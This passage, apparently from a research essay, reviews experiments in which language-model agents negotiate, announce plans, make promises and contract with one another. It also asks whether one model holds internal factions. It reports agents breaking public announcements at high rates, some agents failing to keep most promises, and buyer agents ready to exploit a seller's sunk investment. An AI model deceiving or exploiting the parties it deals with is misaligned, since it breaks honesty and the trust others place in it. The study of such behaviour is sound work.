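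In the baseline results, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games when it ran without step-by-step reasoning. But its rate of invalid agreements, in which some party accepted less than it would have got with no deal, was 67.8%. With reasoning, the rate fell to 14.7%. A faction that later noticed such a mistake would have a reason to reopen the settlement, though Sarker and colleagues did not let any party do so. The agents could exchange concessions within a package, but language models did not trade votes on separate decisions in any of these experiments, so Casella and Palfrey's theorem remains untested on them.

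### Do language models keep their word?

How often AI agents break their word depends heavily on the situation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six well-known games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, heard the other announcements and then acted. In groups made up of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one member has to give up some of its reward or everybody loses. Across the games, GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

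Repeated play made agents keep their word more often in some games but not in others. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Every Claude agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and 12% to 28% did in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke its word 90% to 100% of the time throughout.

However, an agent can break an announcement without betraying the others. Llama agents in the same game said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off than the GPT-5.2 agents. Shi and colleagues measured whether agents kept to their announcements, which are weaker than deals because nobody gives anything up in return.

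They also mixed different models in the same group. Some models treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as nonbinding talk. This led to gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. AIs from different developers might have the same trouble if they planned to merge, since a settlement between factions is of little use if they disagree about what a promise means.

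Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested actual exchanges between two copies of the same model. The copies crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have occurred because players had run out of chips.

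The players could instead negotiate a contract before they started. When another model turned the terms into code that transferred the chips automatically, the players together earned 89% of the maximum possible, compared with 77% without a contract. Contracts in ordinary language, which the other model had to interpret at every move, worked less well. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. The ordinary-language terms were no worse, but players relied on the contract and turned down further trades they still needed.

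Wyse and colleagues found that, on boards where one player could manage alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's earnings by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A powerful AI would have little reason to want such a contract with a weak one. The researchers used separate agents in separate games and did not let them renegotiate, so the results show that enforcement helps but not how long an enforced agreement would last.

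### A deal that can be reopened

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) bears more directly on that. In its experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The adapted product is useless to anyone else, so once the seller has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can offer almost nothing and the seller will still accept.

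One remedy is a contract that gives the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, and each then gains $7,000. But if the buyer may ignore the option and make a lower offer, the seller has the same problem as it had without the contract. The table compares the two models with pairs of people who played the same game in an earlier laboratory study by Hoppe and Schmitz.

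| Contract | People: seller invested | AI agents: seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

People invested more often with a renegotiable contract than with none, perhaps because they treated the agreed price as a standard of fairness. The AI sellers gave the agreed price no weight. They invested in all 288 games in which the buyer could not renegotiate and in none of the 288 in which it could. Their caution was justified, because when Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would offer for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000.

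The researchers had told the agents to maximise profit and had said that the deal was a one-off. Removing either statement made almost no difference. The same pattern appeared when Opus played against itself and when a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played against Sol.

If the factions of a merged agent reasoned like these models, the faction that had to concede first would often refuse a settlement that either side could reopen, and both would lose the gains from the deal. An observer who counted only broken agreements might think such an agent was stable, because its factions would have stopped making agreements that required trust.

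Each game was a single deal, however, so the buyer faced no later loss if it exploited the seller. Repeated dealing gave the power-line factions a reason to keep their word, but this experiment did not test whether Opus and Sol would have invested if they had expected to deal with each other for years.

### Does one trained model contain factions?

All these bargaining experiments used separate agents, even when the agents were copies of one model. Conflict inside a single model is harder to observe. One approach is to test whether the model's preferences are consistent, because a divided committee's preferences may not be. Vetoes can leave the committee unable to rank some options against each other, and majority votes can produce cycles in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

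Evidence summarised in *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that larger language models make more consistent choices. Researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could explain the answers. Such a function fitted larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and their choices between lotteries came closer to expected utility theory. In another study, Seror gave about forty models structured moral dilemmas and found at least one from each major developer that behaved as if it had a fairly stable moral utility function.

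These results are evidence against factions that openly block or outvote one another, but they can't rule out factions that have already reached a full settlement and so choose as a single maximiser would. Both studies also measured answers to questions, and a model might answer consistently but still abandon a plan halfway through a long task.

AI models show some signs of inconsistency over time. Pierucci and colleagues report that GPT-4o discounts the future hyperbolically, the pattern that Ainslie blames for people's abandoned plans. And in the game where one member has to make a sacrifice for the group, GPT-5.2 often announced what it had privately planned and then did something else. Of the announcements it broke, it had planned to break only 4.5%. GPT-5.2 acted after all the others had said what they intended to do, so it may just have changed its plan in response. That is a simpler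 explanation than one part of the model overruling another.

Models that reason in text before answering can also produce what reads like a debate, with objections, replies and changes of direction. But a model can argue about which answer is correct without having opposing goals. To show that a model had factions, researchers would need to find the same sides returning across unrelated decisions, each pressing for the same things and gaining or losing influence as a result. The text may also be a poor guide to what is happening inside the model. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the private plans in their experiment as the model's report of its intentions, not as proof of them.

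None of the experiments described here tested an agent made by merging other agents. Desai and colleagues' agent on the frozen lake served two principals, but neither principal had been a separate agent.
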